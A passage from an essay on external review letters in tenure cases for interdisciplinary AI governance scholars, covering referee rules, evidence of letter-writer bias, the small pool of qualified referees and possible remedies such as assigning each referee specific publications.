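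The University of Maine's *CLAS Guidelines for External Review Letters* exclude junior scholars and close collaborators, as Penn State does, and also require writers to work at an institution with at least a comparable reputation. USC's *UCAPT Chairs Presentation* (2025) requires five independent letters that analyse a couple of the candidate's publications in detail and are preferably two or three pages long. It also tells chairs to explain any issues with the writers, including refusals and the use of interdisciplinary writers.

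These rules are harder to satisfy in a young field. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2018, the year FAccT first met, and became an assistant professor in 2020 would normally get tenure in about 2026 and become a full professor several years later. If a department wants only full professors as referees, most of them will have built their careers in other fields. Cervato and colleagues add that some universities exclude academics outside the United States, who may not know how American tenure works. Such a rule would exclude the European lawyers who know the EU's AI Act best.

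Cervato and colleagues also analysed 75 templates that universities use to request letters. Universities in the top research category ask the writer to compare the candidate with other scholars in 42 of their 52 templates. In 19, they ask whether the candidate should get tenure, at the writer's own university or the candidate's. A law professor might admire a computer scientist's one article on liability but still have to answer that a law school wouldn't give the candidate tenure. The researchers looked for wording on teaching, diversity and the pandemic, among other themes, but not on interdisciplinary research.

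### The writer matters more than the candidate

*External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions* (Madera, Spitzmueller and colleagues, 2024) analysed 995 letters about 195 candidates at one American research university. The researchers coded the letters' language and compared it with the share of positive votes from department, college and university committees. Some features of the language were associated with department and university committee votes. These features were more strongly related to characteristics of the letter writers than to the candidates' productivity or gender.

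UC Merced's *New Study Suggests Chance Plays a Bigger Role Than One Might Think* (2024), an account from Spitzmueller's university, reports that the prestige of a letter writer's institution and the writer's gender were more closely linked to how favourable a letter was than the quality of the candidate's research was. In a later sample of 10,056 letters, described in UC Merced's *Women advocates and men critics* (2025), women wrote more positively than men and expressed less doubt. Candidates with a higher proportion of women among their writers received fewer negative votes and were more likely to win the provost's approval.

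UC Merced presents these results as a matter of luck, since candidates have little say in who writes their letters. But part of the link between a writer's prestige and a favourable letter could arise because well-known professors agree to write only about candidates who are stronger in ways that publication and citation counts don't capture. That explanation works less well for the link with the writer's gender.

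Madera and colleagues' results suggest a risk for AI governance scholars, whose best-qualified reviewers may work at less prestigious universities or in policy schools that a computer science committee knows little about. However, the researchers did not measure how interdisciplinary the candidates were.

### Why criticism is rare

Weyland argues in *Promotion Letters* (2019) that senior scholars usually agree to write only when they expect to support the candidate. If a case looks weak, they say they are too busy, as Weyland admits he has done. A negative letter may lead to someone losing a job, and the candidate might see it. It also takes longer to write, because a fair critic has to read nearly everything in case some of it is good. The letters departments receive are therefore full of praise, with any criticism confined to a subordinate clause.

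Weyland, a political scientist, draws on conversations with colleagues and years of committee service, not on systematic data. In an older survey of full professors, *External Reviews in Tenure and Promotions Decisions*, 92 percent of those asked to write in the previous year had agreed, and they spent an average of 10.6 hours on a tenure letter. The 92 percent figure is compatible with Weyland's account if professors who accepted one request declined others.

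According to Weyland, committees that can't learn much from uniform praise look instead at how many people refused to write, how prominent the writers are and where they work. Each of these signs can mislead in an interdisciplinary case. A computer scientist who declines because half of the record is law is counted the same as one who declines because the work seems poor. Weyland also says that weak candidates often have letter writers of modest prestige from their own niche, but a strong candidate in a small new field may have the same kind of list.

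Self-selection among referees can also help interdisciplinary candidates. Weyland describes referees who agree to write because they fear that a department won't appreciate a candidate's kind of research, and then stress its strengths and play down its weaknesses. An AI governance scholar in a sceptical department might get several such letters. But the committee would learn less from them, and might discount them if it noticed the advocacy.

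### How silence becomes doubt

Even a sympathetic expert can damage an interdisciplinary case. Suppose a computer science department is reviewing the scholar from the earlier example, who has two FAccT papers, a law review article, a philosophy article and a policy article. A computer scientist at another university agrees to write a letter and reads the FAccT papers closely. The reviewer calls them careful but describes the scholar's output as modest, having compared it with the work of colleagues who have published twenty conference papers. The reviewer doesn't mention the law review article because they can't tell whether it is any good.

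A law professor does the reverse, praising the law review article and leaving out the FAccT papers. The committee now has two letters that each cover only one or two publications. Its members rarely see open criticism, so they are used to looking for it in what a letter leaves out. Cervato and colleagues warn that they may read an omission as a negative opinion. Neither letter mentions that the candidate has published five pieces in six years.

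The Computing Research Association's *Promotion and Tenure of Interdisciplinary Faculty* (2008) describes the same problem for a roboticist who publishes in both computer science and mechanical engineering. A senior mechanical engineer may recognize only her papers in mechanical engineering journals and conclude that she has done too little. The memo adds that people inside a discipline know which omissions in a letter are significant and which writers are hypercritical. A computer science committee does not know these things about letters from law professors.

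Letter writers never meet to discuss the case, so a law professor can't explain to a computer scientist what a law review article achieved, as members of a grant panel could.

This account of reviewer mismatch is plausible, but the evidence for it is professional experience. The memo relies on what department heads had seen and says its authors knew of no definitive research on managing interdisciplinary careers. How often committees treat a reviewer's silence as doubt is unknown, and some members may instead assume that a computer scientist had nothing to say about law.

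### How many people could write the letters

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give some idea of how AI researchers divide into groups. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences. They then used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, counting AI governance as ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed.

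They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, so a referee from one side is unlikely to have worked with people from the other. The figure is hard to interpret exactly, because 51 percent of these authors were mixed and they don't make clear how they counted mixed authors' collaborations.

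Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. They summarize this as 5 percent of papers accounting for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two groups, but their detailed results are for authors, not papers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration thus comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone, so it is weak evidence of a shortage of people who understand both sides.

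Few of the 2,328 mixed authors could write a review letter for an AI governance candidate. The keywords are so broad that someone who tests hate-speech filters could count as mixed, because "testing" is on the safety list and "hate speech" is on the ethics list. Many of the authors are also presumably students or company employees.

No one has counted the qualified referees, so the shares in this estimate are guesses. Suppose 15 percent of the mixed authors are senior enough, a third of those work at comparable American universities, and a tenth of those know governance research well. That leaves about 12 people. If the candidate has worked or trained with three of them and two-thirds of the other nine agree to write, the department gets six letters. If only a twentieth know governance research well, about six people are eligible before accounting for conflicts and refusals.

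The rule against letters from collaborators probably excludes some of the best judges. A computer scientist who needs a lawyer who understands machine learning will look for one as a co-author, and that lawyer can then no longer serve as an independent referee. A candidate with ten papers, each written with four new co-authors, has 40 co-authors, while a philosopher with ten single-authored articles has none. The best-connected researchers are also the most likely to have worked with any given candidate.

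Universities have good reason not to use co-authors as external reviewers, since co-authors would be judging their own work. One compromise is to let collaborators explain what the candidate contributed but leave the evaluation to others. UC Santa Cruz gives less weight to letters from people with an ongoing relationship to the candidate. Case Western's medical school asks team colleagues for letters about the candidate's part in joint research, separately from the external referees' letters.

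Relaxing the rules on where referees work would also enlarge the pool. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) urges universities to accept some letters from industry and government laboratories. Many people who know how AI companies test dangerous capabilities work at those companies. But a candidate who studies how to regulate those companies might reasonably object to such a referee.

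The conference data provide very little information about referees in law and philosophy because the sample contains no law reviews, philosophy journals or books. FAccT and a second conference on AI ethics and society, where such scholars are most likely to appear, supplied only about a fifth of the papers. Adding law reviews wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a single-authored article creates no link in a co-authorship network. This method could miss dozens of law professors able to judge an article on AI liability.

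### Six letters for one candidate

Suppose the computer science department in the earlier example needs six letters. The chair and the candidate suggest 14 names. Two are the candidate's co-authors, including the political scientist who helped write the policy article. One supervised the candidate's dissertation, one works at an AI company, and one is a policy institute researcher without professorial rank. Excluding these five leaves nine people. Three decline, two of them because they feel unable to assess a record partly outside their field.

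The six who agree could divide up the work like this:

| Referees | What they can assess well | What they will probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Two computer scientists | Both FAccT papers | Law and philosophy articles |
| Two law professors | Law review article, legal side of the policy article | FAccT papers, philosophy article |
| One philosopher | Philosophy article | FAccT papers, law review article |
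| One public policy professor | Policy article | FAccT papers, philosophy article |

The department has met its target, but the philosophy article has one expert reader and no other publication has more than three. A candidate who worked only on machine learning could have had six expert readers for every paper.

The computer scientists on the committee will probably focus mainly on the two letters from their own field. Suppose each referee has a 20 percent chance of writing a lukewarm letter, whatever the others write. The chance that at least half of the letters from computer science are lukewarm is 36 percent when there are two of them, but only 10 percent when there are six. The interdisciplinary candidate with two such letters is therefore at greater risk than a candidate with six, even if every referee is equally generous.

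The chair could reduce this risk by replacing one law professor and one computer scientist with two people who study AI liability across both fields. They could judge whether the legal argument and the technical claims fit together, which none of the six specialists can do with confidence. But the department would then have only one letter from a conventional computer scientist, and some members might suspect that the chair had picked reviewers who would favor the candidate.

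The refusals also need an explanation. A committee that counts refusals in the way Weyland describes could see six acceptances from nine requests as a mild warning. If the chair records that two people declined because of the mix of fields, the committee has less reason to doubt the quality of the work.

### Remedies

Choosing referees from every field a candidate works in ensures that someone competent reads each publication. However, it does not stop a committee from misreading the letters, and may make misreading more likely, because more referees will discuss only part of the record. It also subjects the candidate to several fields' standards at once.

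A more direct approach is to tell each referee which part of the record to assess. The Computing Research Association's memo suggests asking writers to judge from their own area of expertise while recognizing that the candidate's research is interdisciplinary. A department could also name the publications each referee should cover. If the committee knows that the law professor was asked only about the law review and policy articles, it has no reason to read anything into the professor's silence about the FAccT papers. At least one referee would still have to assess the whole record, since the main contribution may lie in how the parts fit together.

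This would take very little effort. Cervato and colleagues found that all but two of the institutions let department or committee chairs modify the template. The request for comparisons would also need to change, so that the law professor compares the candidate's law review article with other scholarship on liability, rather than comparing the candidate's whole output with a law professor's.

Zierler, Posner and Summerside's *APT Toolkit* (2024) includes a University of Washington model request for external reviews of interdisciplinary candidates. In it, the university tells referees that it values interdisciplinary research and asks them to assess the candidate as an interdisciplinary researcher. This may make a referee more sympathetic, but the request doesn't specify which publications to cover, so a computer scientist could still skip a candidate's law review article without explanation.

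The Computing Research Association also recommends adding an expert from the candidate's other field to the committee, with a significant role in choosing the referees. A law professor could suggest better referees and tell the computer scientists whether a letter is lukewarm by the standards of legal academics. But one outsider covers only one field, so the candidate in the example would still have nobody on the committee to interpret the philosopher's letter. Amato and colleagues instead propose that the department document, for example in the chair's letter, how it will judge the candidate by the standards of the interdisciplinary field.

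None of these sources reports a test of any of the three remedies. UC Merced suggests giving letters a standard structure with specific questions, which is similar to the remedy of naming the part of the work to assess. The support for this structure comes from research on job interviews, which found that more structured interviews predicted job performance better.

Some evidence suggests that the content of letters can affect how candidates are treated. Masters-Waage, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Underrepresented minority faculty in the USA face a double standard*, found that minority women were treated less unequally when referees emphasized their scholarship. However, referees may have written more about scholarship when it was better, and the finding concerns race and gender, not interdisciplinary research.

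The remedies for reviewer mismatch are untested and rest on the judgment of people experienced in tenure review, and a test of another review procedure is a reason for caution about such judgment. In *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure*, Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues (2026) used 1,804 decisions at six universities, where some departments happened to have several candidates for the same rank in one year and others had only one. Black and Hispanic candidates received 9 percent fewer negative department votes when there were several candidates. Of the professors surveyed, all of whom had served on promotion committees, only 17 percent had expected this arrangement to help minority candidates, while 43 percent had expected separate evaluation to help them.

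Universities could test the instruction to referees in a similar way. They could add it to a random half of their requests for letters about interdisciplinary candidates, then compare how much of each record the letters cover and how the committees vote. Several universities would have to take part to provide enough cases.
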